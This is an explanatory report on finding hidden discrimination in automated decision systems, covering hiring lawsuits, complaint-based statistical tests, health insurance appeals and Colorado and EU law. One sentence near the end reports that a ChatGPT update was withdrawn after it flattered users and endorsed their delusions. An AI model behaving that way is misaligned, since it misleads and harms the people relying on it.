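The disability claim shows how hard it is for an outsider to describe a hidden proxy. In March Judge Lin dismissed the claim of a cancer survivor with asthma because the complaint did not explain how the tools could discriminate by physical disability. The applicants then alleged that the tools pick up interruptions in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment and recovery. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that the judge accepted these additions in June but struck out a new theory of race discrimination that went beyond what she had allowed. The applicants still have to show that the tools use these patterns.

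State law has become more important as federal enforcement has shrunk. California law is particularly useful to applicants outside the state, because Judge Lin ruled in June that Workday's headquarters in California gave the state claims a sufficient basis. California regulations in force since October 2025 also require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. They treat bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant to a discrimination claim, so an employer that wants credit for its tests will probably have to disclose them.

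### A combination that standard audits leave out

In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union and other lawyers filed a complaint with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC on behalf of a woman known as D.K., who is Deaf and Indigenous. She had worked at the software company Intuit for several years when she applied for promotion to a seasonal manager's job. Intuit asked her to record a video interview on HireVue's platform. According to the complaint, she asked for human captioning and Intuit refused. After rejecting her, Intuit advised her to practise "active listening".

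The complaint alleges that automated speech recognition works less well for Deaf speakers and for speakers of some Indigenous varieties of English, so D.K. might have been at a disadvantage for both reasons. New York City's required audits would not list this combination because they leave out disability. More detailed categories would not help much, because so few applicants would fall into them. If one applicant in 100 were an Indigenous woman, and one in 200 of those women were Deaf, a pool of 100,000 applicants would contain five people like D.K.

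D.K. could see a problem without statistics because she knew what she had asked for and what Intuit had told her. An employer that refuses a reasonable accommodation can break disability law even if its software scores everyone perfectly. Her accommodation claim could therefore succeed even where an audit would have had too few people to test.

The AI part of D.K.'s claim depends on facts she could not see. Intuit and HireVue deny wrongdoing. Intuit says it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue says Intuit did not use an AI assessment in this interview. If HireVue is right, the theory about speech recognition scores fails, whatever happened with the captions. Like Mobley, D.K. would need the companies' records to establish whether a model had scored her.

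### Cases with and without access to evidence

In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) tried to measure how much such records matter. Stewart collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in 19 countries and in fields ranging from employment to criminal justice, and recorded how much evidence the challengers had obtained about each system. Stewart classed their access as full if they had inputs, outputs and either the system's logic or comparable cases, and as partial if they had outputs or could infer patterns from aggregate data.

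| Access to evidence | Favourable outcome | Unfavourable outcome | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 1 |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 30 |
| None | 1 | 10 | 17 |

Among resolved cases, challengers with some access succeeded in 101 of 109, and those without access succeeded in 1 of 11. The one success without access was a case in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry. All six failures with full access were lawsuits against online platforms, which Stewart attributes to the immunity American law gives platforms for their users' content. Once people had evidence, the quality of the explanation they received made almost no difference.

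The gap between 93% and 9% does not show that access to evidence causes people to win. Lawyers turn down cases they cannot prove, and people who obtain evidence that shows no wrongdoing may drop their cases before a court rules. Judges may also be more willing to order disclosure in strong cases, so the strength of a case could explain both the access and the win. Stewart acknowledges all of this and calls the result diagnostic rather than causal.

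Stewart's method of gathering cases also favours successful ones. A "favourable outcome" includes a settlement of at least $50,000 or a regulator's formal finding, and Stewart searched regulators' published enforcement actions for such settlements and findings. Government agencies and well-funded organisations brought 85 of the resolved cases, and all 85 had access to evidence. Investigations that agencies dropped without publishing anything would not appear.

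Stewart did all the coding alone. Recoding 50 cases two weeks later gave the same access rating for 47 and the same outcome for 48, which shows consistency but not whether another coder would agree. Under one rule for borderline cases, Stewart coded partial access if challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised people over 50, and no access if they could only say it was biased. This is a particular concern because a case could be coded as having access simply because it was strong. The no-access category has only 11 resolved cases, so moving two successful cases into it would raise its success rate from 9% to 23%. The paper also reports 10 unfavourable outcomes for this category in one table and 12 in another.

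Particular cases provide more convincing evidence. The EEOC sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, over software that rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and settled for $365,000 in 2023. According to the agency's complaint, one rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent date of birth but otherwise the same details, and received an interview. Her second application served as a comparator for the first, and the agency could then examine outcomes for other applicants.

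Stewart proposes a legal right to do something similar. After an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of their application to a protected copy of the system. In Stewart's invented example, a 58-year-old changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and her score rises from 0.42 to 0.71. With this right, Mobley could have changed his college or removed a gap in employment, and the result would not have depended on the employers' contracts with Workday. Like matched résumés, these tests would be less good at finding disparate impact, and they would miss interactions that the applicant did not think to try.

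### The Apple Card investigation

Evidence can also count against a complaint. In November 2019 the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson wrote on Twitter that Apple's new credit card had given him 20 times the credit limit of his wife, Jamie, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, described a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, soon raised Jamie Hansson's limit, and New York's Department of Financial Services opened an investigation.

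The department examined underwriting data on nearly 400,000 applicants in the state. In March 2021 it reported that women and men with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results, and that it had found no unlawful discrimination. The bank could explain the decisions that applicants had complained about by lawful factors such as debt, income and missed payments. Lenders assess each person's credit record, though many couples had assumed that shared finances entitled them to the same terms. Someone who has only been an authorised user on a spouse's card may have a much thinner record.

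Individual complaints can all be true and still misrepresent how a system treats applicants overall. Suppose 100,000 couples applied, and in 1% of them one spouse got a tenth of the other's credit limit. If wives and husbands got the lower limit equally often, it would go to 500 of each. If only the wives posted about it, the public would see what looked like strong evidence of bias against women, even though the system had no such bias.

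The department's finding also has limits, and it concerns only New York applicants in the card's early months. Comparing people with similar credit characteristics is a sensible way to test whether a lender treats them alike, but it leaves out any disadvantage already present in their credit histories. If more wives than husbands had little credit history because the family's accounts were in the husband's name, women could receive lower credit limits on average and the comparison would still show no gap.

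The complaints did expose other problems. The department criticised the bank for poor customer service and a lack of transparency, which had kept people from finding out why their limit was low or getting it reconsidered promptly.

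## Counting appeals and complaints together to find a harmed group

In the Apple Card affair, the public could count the women who complained but not the men with the same problem. An organisation that received every complaint about a decision system could compare each group's share of the complaints with its share of the applicants. If a group's share of the complaints is much larger, its members may be suffering more harm, or they may just complain more readily.

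### Who appeals

American health insurance has some of the best figures on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 or over. Nearly all members need the insurer's approval before some expensive treatments, and insurers have begun to use AI to review the requests. The percentages below come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research organisation KFF, and the numbers of appeals and reversals are calculated from them.

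| Stage in 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | – |
| Denied in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Denials appealed | About 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
| Denials reversed in full or in part | About 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

Appeal and reversal rates differed widely among the insurers. Members of Kaiser's plans appealed 1.6% of denials, while members of CVS's plans appealed 19.9%. Kaiser reversed 51% of the denials that members appealed, while Centene reversed 95.5%.

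These figures do not mean that four in five denials were wrong. As KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document that the appeal then supplied. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal. Suppose patients appeal a share *a* of all denials and reviewers, who are always right, reverse a share *v* of those. Then *av* of all denials were wrong. Nobody has reviewed the remaining 1 − *a*, which could all be right or all be wrong, so the wrongly denied share lies between *av* and *av* + (1 − *a*). If patients appeal 10% and win 80%, the range is 8% to 98%. The 2024 figures give almost the same range, which is between 380,000 and 4 million wrong denials. An independent reviewer could narrow it by checking a random sample of only 400 unappealed denials, which would show the share of wrong ones to within about five percentage points.

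*Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024), a survey of 1,340 American adults, found that less affluent people were significantly less likely to appeal, as were people who underestimated the chance of winning. According to Scholars Strategy Network's summary of the research, *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*, someone earning $25,000 a year was 9 percentage points less likely to appeal than someone earning $100,000. Among those who did appeal, people in worse health won less often, as did Black patients on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes.

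Insurers' records show a similar pattern by income but a different one by race. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* describes a study of 51,299 denied claims from privately insured adults. Patients with household incomes below $50,000, or their doctors, contested fewer denials than richer patients and won less often. Patients from disadvantaged racial and ethnic groups also contested fewer denials, but won more often than white patients. The researchers suggest that some patients in these groups contested only denials that were plainly wrong. The data did not show whether the patient or the doctor started each challenge, which matters because appeals are expensive for clinics too. *Variation in medical claim denials* cites a study in which appealing cost about half of the revenue at stake.

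Appeal and success rates also depend on what counts as an appeal. In the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a survey of privately insured adults under 65, about half of those who had been denied coverage said they had challenged the denial. Many of the others thought a challenge would make no difference, doubted that they had the right to make one, or did not know whom to contact. Only 30% of people who challenged a refusal to approve treatment in advance said the insurer then approved what the doctor had recommended, and another quarter got approval for something else. Survey respondents may count a phone call as a challenge, while the Medicare figures cover only formal appeals. The Center for Health Journalism's *Health insurers deny care across the board* (2026) cites a KFF finding that people with Affordable Care Act marketplace plans appealed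 fewer than 1% of denied claims.

This evidence is about how people use appeals and does not itself show that insurers discriminate. Researchers disagree on who gets more denials. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* found more denials among low-income patients and patients from minority groups, and linked the differences to billing errors and to services that plans did not cover. Miranda Yaver, a health policy researcher who surveyed patients about all kinds of care, told the Center for Health Journalism that she had found only modest differences in who gets denials and larger differences in what happens afterwards.

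Inferring harm from appeals is risky when one group appeals more readily than another. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests from each of two groups, and 500 of the denials in each group are wrong. The first group files 120 appeals and wins 96. The second files 60, choosing only the clearest cases, and wins 54. Counting successful appeals would suggest that the first group had suffered more wrong denials, while comparing success rates (80% and 90%) would suggest that the second had.

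### From a share of complaints to a rate of harm

A statistical test can still use complaints if there is some limit to how unequally groups complain. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a test for a database where people report bad experiences with a particular system. The administrator needs to know only which groups each reporter belongs to and each group's share of the system's whole population. The administrator does not need records of the system's decisions, which Mobley and the other applicants could not get from Workday.

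Suppose 10,000 people apply to Nadia's city for the housing benefit, and 1,000 of them are immigrant women over 50. The city receives 400 complaints, 70 of them from these women. They make up 10% of applicants and file 17.5% of complaints, so their share of complaints is 1.75 times their share of applicants. The test flags a group when there is strong evidence that this ratio exceeds a threshold, β, which the administrator chooses.

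The administrator can infer something about harm from the ratio if they can also put a bound on how readily the group complains. In the steps below, P means probability, and P(harm | group) is the probability of harm for a member of the group.

1. The aim is to find the group's relative risk, P(harm | group) / P(harm), which is its rate of harm divided by the average rate.

2. The number of reports divided by the number of harms is called the report-to-incidence ratio. It counts mistaken reports as well as true ones. The administrator assumes that the group's ratio is at most *b* times the average ratio.

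3. By Bayes' rule, the group's share of reports divided by its share of the population equals P(report | group) / P(report). In the city, 7% of the immigrant women over 50 complained, compared with 4% of all applicants, and 7/4 is again 1.75.

4. A group's reporting rate is its rate of harm multiplied by its report-to-incidence ratio. Over-representation among the reports therefore equals the relative risk multiplied by the group's relative readiness to report.

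5. If the over-representation is at least β and the relative readiness is at most *b*, the relative risk must be at least β/*b*.

With β = 1.75 and *b* = 1.25, the women's risk of harm is at least 1.4 times the average. If they might complain 1.75 times as readily as the average applicant, this lower bound drops to 1, so the complaints are not evidence of greater harm.

The weak point is *b*, because nobody can work it out from the reports. In the invented Apple Card example, wives and husbands got the lower credit limit equally often, but only wives posted about it. Wives were half of the population, so they were over-represented among complaints by a factor of 2, entirely because they were readier to post. An administrator who assumed *b* = 1.25 would have wrongly concluded that wives suffered at least 1.6 times the average harm.

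### The harmed group that keeps quiet

By the same equation, a group can suffer badly without the test flagging it. Suppose the city wrongly refuses 20% of all applicants but 40% of immigrant women over 50, or 400 of the 1,000 who apply. On average, one in five wrongly refused applicants complains, but only 8% of these 400 women do, perhaps because the form is in Dutch or they fear trouble with the authorities. They send 32 of the city's 400 complaints, or 8%, although they are 10% of applicants. Their risk of wrongful refusal is twice the average, but they are under-represented among complainants, so no threshold above 1 would flag them.

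A low threshold helps only if the group is not too reluctant to complain. With β = 1.2, the test will eventually flag a group with twice the average risk if its readiness to complain is more than 60% of the average. Evidence from health insurance gives some reason to worry, since people with low incomes contest fewer denials. A test based on complaints is likely to work best for groups with the time, language skills and confidence to complain, so an empty list of flagged groups is only weak evidence that other groups are unharmed.

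The complaints also have to come from people both inside and outside the group. More than 15,000 people joined the age discrimination collective action against Workday, but their complaints could not be used for this kind of test for age, because nobody under 40 was allowed to join.

### Checking after every report

An administrator would like to check for harm as each report arrives instead of waiting a year. Ordinary significance tests are unsuitable for this because they allow for only one look at the data. If a group's true share of reports were exactly at the threshold, repeating an ordinary test after every report would almost certainly produce a false alarm eventually. Dai and colleagues therefore use sequential tests, which limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, however often the administrator checks.

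Their preferred version works like a bet. For each group, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that the next report will come from that group, at odds that would be fair if the group's share of reports were exactly β times its share of the population. If μ is the group's share of the population, the gambler's money after each report is multiplied by

1 + λ(*x* − βμ)

where *x* is 1 if the report came from the group and 0 if it did not, and λ is the stake, between 0 and 1. If the group's share of reports is really no more than βμ, the gambler cannot expect to gain, whatever the stake. A theorem called Ville's inequality then limits the luck: the probability of ever turning one dollar into *K* dollars is at most 1/*K*. The administrator who will accept a 10% chance of a false alarm can flag the group when the gambler reaches $10.

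With μ = 10%, β = 1.75 and a stake of 0.5, each report from the group multiplies the money by about 1.41, and each report from anyone else multiplies it by about 0.91. If the group sends 17.5% of the reports, gains and losses balance on average. If it sends 30%, the money typically reaches $10 after about 60 reports. The actual method adjusts the stake after every report, based on the reports so far, so that the money grows almost as fast as it would have with the best fixed stake.

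An administrator who watches many groups runs one bet for each and multiplies the amount the gambler must reach by the number of groups, which statisticians call a Bonferroni correction. With 115 groups, that amount rises from $10 to $1,150. Because money grows exponentially in a winning bet, the group that sends 30% of the reports would need about 180 reports instead of 60. It would need about 340 if the administrator watched all 59,049 subgroups that ten yes/no attributes can define.

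Having small groups is a greater problem than having many groups. Suppose one group is 10% of the population and sends 20% of the reports, while another is 1% and sends 2%. With β = 1.2, 115 groups and the best possible stake, the test would flag the larger group after about 270 reports and the smaller one after about 3,100. A rare combination such as D.K.'s, with perhaps five people among 100,000 applicants, will never produce enough reports.

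### Vaccine reports in the order they arrived

Dai and colleagues tried the method on a harm that is now well established. Covid-19 vaccines slightly raise the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, mainly in young men. Researchers established who was most affected well after the first cases, by analysing reports to VAERS, the American government's database of possible side effects. Dai and colleagues went through the myocarditis reports in chronological order and tested 29 groups defined by sex and age, with a 10% chance of a false alarm.

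They also chose β by considering the group's own rate of harm instead of its risk relative to the average. Suppose members who have suffered no harm still file reports at up to twice the population's average reporting rate. False reports alone could then make the group up to twice as common among the reports as in the population. If the group is more than twice as common, some of its reports must be true. The researchers therefore began with β = 2 and then tried higher values.

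| Betting-style test | Men aged 18–29 flagged | Boys aged 12–17 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | After 61 reports (23 March 2021) | After 241 reports (8 May) |
| β = 2.5 | After 69 reports (28 March) | After 259 reports (11 May) |
| β = 3 | After 80 reports (5 April) | After 302 reports (15 May) |

The test flagged the boys later partly because American regulators did not authorise a vaccine for ages 12 to 15 until May. To see how much luck affected the test's speed, the researchers also shuffled all the reports 100 times. In about 80 of the shuffles, the test with β = 2 flagged at least one group within the first 100 reports.

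These numbers are impressively small, but the experiment was easier than finding discrimination. The researchers knew to look for myocarditis, which an administrator early in 2021 could have learned only from doctors' case reports. Health professionals and manufacturers must report certain events to VAERS, so it depends less than an appeals office does on people choosing to complain. Rejected applicants also usually cannot tell whether the rejection was wrong, whereas a patient with myocarditis has a diagnosis.

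### Simulated complaints about mortgages

The second experiment deals more directly with discrimination. In 2021 journalists at The Markup found racial disparities in American mortgage approvals in 2019 that remained after they accounted for applicants' finances. Dai and colleagues used the same public data for about 183,000 applicants to three of the largest lenders, and defined 115 groups by combining sex, race and age. They counted a refusal as harm if the applicant had a healthy ratio of debt to income.

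Nobody had collected complaints about these refusals, so the researchers simulated them in three ways. In the first, the share of refused applicants who reported fell from 90% of those with a healthy debt ratio to 10% of those in the worst of four categories. In the second, everyone who was refused reported. In the third, which the researchers thought unlikely, the first pattern was reversed, and 10% of the wronged applicants reported, compared with 90% of those in the worst financial position.

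The table shows how many reports the betting-style test needed before its first alarm and the true relative risk of the group it flagged, both averaged over 100 random orderings.

| Threshold | Healthier applicants report more | Everyone refused reports | Healthier applicants report less |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1.2 | 638 reports, risk 1.70 | 519 reports, risk 1.65 | 403 reports, risk 1.65 |
| β = 1.4 | 1,542 reports, risk 1.77 | 1,073 reports, risk 1.72 | 718 reports, risk 1.68 |
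| β = 1.6 | 4,157 reports, risk 1.82 | 2,714 reports, risk 1.75 | 1,688 reports, risk 1.71 |
| β = 1.8 | 16,425 reports, risk 1.98 (99 of 100 runs) | 9,977 reports, risk 1.89 | 4,629 reports, risk 1.76 |

Raising β from 1.2 to 1.8 made the test about 11 to 26 times slower, and the groups it found were only somewhat worse off. In one run, the researchers stopped the test after 40,000 reports without an alarm. A more conventional sequential test, which compares a running count with a rising limit, did much worse. With β = 1.8, it raised no alarm in any of the 100 runs when healthier applicants reported more, and it failed in 24 runs when everyone reported. A looser version of that test, whose guarantee holds only for large samples, was far quicker but less reliable. At one setting, it stopped after an average of 271 reports, and the groups it flagged had an average risk of 1.05, hardly more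 than anyone else's.

Dai and colleagues suggest starting with a low threshold and raising it once the test flags a group. Raising the threshold this way is statistically valid with this method and gives a better idea of how serious the harm is.

The groups flagged by the betting-style test had a higher relative risk than the theory guaranteed. When everyone reported, the most vocal group filed 2.3 times the average number of reports per harm. With β = 1.8, the guaranteed relative risk is therefore only 1.8/2.3, or 0.78, so a flagged group could have been harmed less than average. The flagged groups had a relative risk of 1.89. In these data, the groups that complained most were also badly treated, but an administrator could not have known that from the complaints.

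The simulation made detection easier than it would be in practice in two ways. First, a person's chance of reporting depended only on their debt ratio. An older Black woman was as likely to report as a young white man with the same debt ratio, so the simulation did not test what happens when a harmed group reports less than others. Second, far more people reported than normally would. At the 11.5% appeal rate in Medicare Advantage, 519 reports would require about 4,500 refusals. At a rate of 1%, they would require about 52,000, and the 9,977 reports needed with β = 1.8 would require about a million. A large lender or a national benefits agency might have that many refusals, but few individual employers would.

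### Who should run it

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) discusses who could collect the reports. The company that operates the system knows when it changed the model and can reverse the change, but it can also define the problem narrowly, ignore an alarm or keep it secret. An organisation that buys the system, such as a hospital, can put pressure on the supplier and change how its own staff use the product.

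A regulator or charity is more independent but knows little beyond what people report and must act through publicity or the courts. Charities also run out of money. The follow-up paper gives the example of UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay that no longer exists. For discrimination, a regulator with the power to demand the operator's records seems the best choice, because reports alone cannot show whether a group was harmed or just complained more.

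### False reports and missing groups

Reports are easy to fake. Suppose immigrant women over 50 send 40 of the city's 400 complaints, or 10%, which is exactly their share of the applicants. A campaigner who filed 37 false complaints in their name would push their share of complaints above 17.5%. An operator could also hide real harm by inventing complaints from other people. If the women sent 100 of the 400 complaints, 172 invented ones would bring their share below 17.5%. The administrator can make faking harder by requiring a case number for every report and checking a random sample against the files, though both steps may put off people who are afraid to identify themselves.

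Honest reports can also be misleading. If a newspaper runs a story about one group, more members of that group will report, and the test may flag the group although the system treats them no differently than before. Dai and colleagues cite review bombing, in which crowds flood a website with hostile reviews, as a reason to expect such waves. They leave open whether the administrator should publish interim results. Publishing them might encourage people with the same experience to report, but would also attract copycats.

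Group membership is hard to record for both parts of the ratio. People who report can state their own race, age or disability, an advantage over an audit that relies on an employer's incomplete records. But the administrator also needs each group's share of everyone the system judged. In the vaccine experiment, the reports did not include race, and the government published vaccination rates by age and by sex but not for the two combined, so the researchers estimated the combined figures by multiplying.

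Errors in such estimates can make a group seem over-represented among complaints when it is not. If a group makes up 10% of applicants and files 10% of complaints, but the administrator believes it makes up only 6% of applicants, its share of complaints will look 1.67 times as large as expected. The administrator would need to get the correct figure from the operator or a survey of applicants.

The groups need not be demographic. Dai and colleagues suggest grouping reports about a medicine by batch, to catch a manufacturing fault. In the Dutch benefits scandal, officials could have run the test on parents' objections grouped by childminding agency, without any record of the parents' origins.

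### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm means that a group is over-represented among the reports. It would be unfair to treat this as proof of discrimination, but wasteful to only answer each report separately. The follow-up paper compares how two American databases handle reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes complaints about banks and lenders to the companies, which must respond to each customer. Academics have found patterns in the complaints, but the process is meant to resolve them one by one. The officials who run VAERS instead look for vaccine side effects that are reported more often than expected, which then lead to further research.

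For a decision system, investigators should next examine the operator's full records, including those of people who never complained. They could compare error rates for the flagged group and everyone else, or resubmit applications with one detail changed. If the disparity is real, the operator can correct the system and reopen the group's other cases, so that people who did not complain also get a remedy. If the operator refuses access, a charity could cite the alarm in asking a court to order disclosure. The administrator should settle these steps in advance, because the Dutch tax authority had a clear internal warning in 2017 but no obligation to act on it.

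### Reporting schemes already in use

Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme for widely used AI systems that collects individual reports, analyses them continuously and acts on the results. Some projects do part of this. In 2020 and 2021 the Mozilla Foundation asked people to install a browser extension and report YouTube recommendations they regretted watching. The pooled reports showed that people who did not speak English were worst affected, which no single viewer could have known. YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. Ride-hailing drivers use a tool called FairFare to pool their pay records, which has helped them to organise and has influenced legislation.

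People also pool complaints informally on social media. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT about a week after users began posting examples of it flattering them and endorsing their delusions. The complaints worked because the fault affected nearly everyone and the posts were entertaining. Posts about a fault that affected only older disabled applicants would be unlikely to spread in the same way.

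At least two organisations collect reports specifically of algorithmic harm. AlgorithmWatch, a German campaign group, announced in *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025) an online form for people who suspect that an algorithm has discriminated against them. It promised to investigate the reports and confront companies and politicians with the evidence. The Algorithmic Justice League, an American campaign group, asks in its *HARM REPORT* about good experiences with algorithms as well as bad ones.

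The German form is well suited to reporting discrimination based on unexpected combinations of attributes. In *Report algorithmic discrimination!*, AlgorithmWatch warns that an algorithm might disadvantage a category as odd as female dog owners over 40 in one postcode, and asks people to describe what they entered into the system. People can report any system anonymously and in their own words, which makes reporting easier but the reports harder to count.

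Such forms will probably capture only a small part of the harm. The German broadcaster DW reports that more than 13% of people in Germany, or about 9 million, said they had experienced discrimination in the past 12 months. tuenews' *Discrimination Inquiries in Germany Reach Record High* (2026) reports that the federal anti-discrimination agency received 13,067 requests for advice in 2025. That was a record, but it was only about one request for every 700 people who said they had experienced discrimination. New York's complaint channel for hiring tools received hardly any complaints.

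People use an appeals body when they know a decision has gone against them and can easily find where to challenge it. Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews social media companies' decisions to remove or keep content, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. Where it could see the content, it disagreed with the company 59% of the time. It has not tested whether some groups of users fare worse, but it at least has many cases about the same few companies. To run such a test, AlgorithmWatch would need many reports about a single system. It would also need figures on everyone subject to that system's decisions, and usually only the operator has those figures.

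## Colorado and the European Union: duties to test compared with rights to human review

A company may have no legal duty to look for discrimination in its decision system, even if complaints about the system follow a pattern. In 2024 Colorado became the first American state to pass a broad AI law, which would have imposed such a duty. The state repealed the law in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, due to apply from 1 January 2027, gives people who receive an unfavorable decision an explanation and a chance to ask for human review. The European Union has rules on both testing and human review.

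### The duty that Colorado repealed

According to the law blog Byte Back (2026), the 2024 Colorado AI Act required companies that developed or used "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which included both disparate treatment and disparate impact. A company using such a system had to run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact every year. If it discovered that the system had discriminated, it had to tell the attorney general within 90 days.

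The law did not prescribe a statistical test. An employer whose model passed separate tests for sex and age would have had a fair argument that it had taken reasonable care, even if the model rejected most older women. The attorney general could have answered that the employer should have foreseen the combined effect of sex and age, but no court had to decide the question.

The 2024 law also gave individuals rights very similar to those in the law that replaced it. A rejected applicant could have learned the main reasons for the decision, corrected wrong data and appealed, with human review where technically feasible. In 2026 the legislature dropped the duties to test and rewrote the rights to appeal.

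### What the new act requires

The new duties in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) apply when a system's output materially influences a decision about a job, education, housing, a loan, insurance, health care or public services. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The bill covers far more tools than New York City's hiring law, but both laws exempt tools that only summarise information for a human reader.

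A company that uses such a system has four main obligations.

1. Before the decision, it must give notice that it uses the system. A prominent public notice is enough.

2. Within 30 days of an adverse outcome, it must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how to find out the system's name and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.

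3. It must let the person correct factual errors in that data. This does not extend to "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".

4. It must offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer needs training, authority to override the decision, and enough information to understand the main factors behind the output. The reviewer must consider relevant evidence and must not "default to the system output".

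None of this requires anyone to compare groups. Developers must tell their customers about known limitations and risks, but one that has never tested for discrimination may have nothing to report. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time employee.

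The act helps people who sue under Colorado's existing discrimination law. It confirms that both the developer and the user of a system can be liable, whereas Derek Mobley needed almost a year and a half to establish that a software vendor could be. It also divides fault between developer and user, and voids contract terms that shift one company's liability for its own discrimination to the other. Complying with the act is not a defence.

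### Arguments over the change

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 law while complaining that it created a "complex compliance regime", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Businesses agreed, and both houses passed the replacement by large majorities. Supporters of the replacement can fairly point out that discrimination remains illegal and that a general duty of care leaves companies unsure how much testing is enough. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new act is still broader than California's comparable regulations, which apply only where technology substantially replaces human decision-making.

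Colorado repealed the impact assessments, the part of its law most likely to make a company measure outcomes. For discrimination, it is therefore hard to accept the description in PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) of the change as a shift of focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, objects to the loss of the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) also criticises the exemptions and the lack of any right for individuals to enforce the act in court. The group has the stronger argument on hidden discrimination, because a ban deters a company only if somebody can prove a breach, and rejected applicants rarely have the records to do so.

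### A lawsuit and unfinished rules

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to block Colorado's 2024 law, arguing that it violated free speech and equal protection. The US Justice Department moved to join the case. The law's repeal removed many of the disputed provisions, but a federal proposal in July still singled out the repealed ban on algorithmic discrimination, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026).

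The lawsuit could also delay the new act. The attorney general agreed to a court order that bars enforcement of the 2024 law or any replacement passed in the same session. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the order covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was still suspended. Companies still have to prepare for January, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, wrote in November that the new year would mark the real start of compliance.

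The attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date. The August draft from the Colorado Department of Law (2026) would add to the act by requiring companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse outcome and, on request, the person's score. Where feasible, the reviewer would have to be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did, and could not use automated decision technology to help with the review. A company that refused a review because it was not commercially reasonable would have to prove that. Companies would normally have 45 days to finish a review.

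Business groups want narrower disclosure and review requirements. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argues that applicants could use disclosed scores to work out a model's logic. SIFMA (2026), a finance industry association, wants companies to be able to refuse reviews of high-volume decisions, such as rejected job applications, as long as they state the criteria. CCIA (2026), which represents technology companies, warns that requests about routine matters would leave less time for serious ones.

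CCIA has a point about routine matters, but reviewing job applications need not be unmanageable. If an employer rejects 10,000 applicants a year, 10% ask for a review, and each review takes 20 minutes, one person could do the work in about two months. SIFMA's exception would also remove review from the decisions where an automated pattern can affect the most people.

### Article 22 and two European rulings

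The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 22 allows them only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision.

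The word "solely" could have left a large gap, because a company can add a human who approves whatever the system recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union narrowed this gap in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had calculated a score for how likely a loan applicant was to repay, and a lender then refused the loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A hiring vendor's score could plausibly count too.

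In February 2025 the court ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

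### The AI Act's duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 is closer to Colorado's repealed law. It classifies systems for hiring, credit scoring and deciding on public benefits as high-risk. Their developers must examine training and test data for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. The act lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. If they have reason to think a system breaches the act, they must correct, withdraw or disable it.

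Some users of these systems must also assess the impact on fundamental rights before first use. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to score credit or price life and health insurance, but not ordinary private employers. A person who faces a significant adverse decision based on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but the act gives them no right to appeal the decision.

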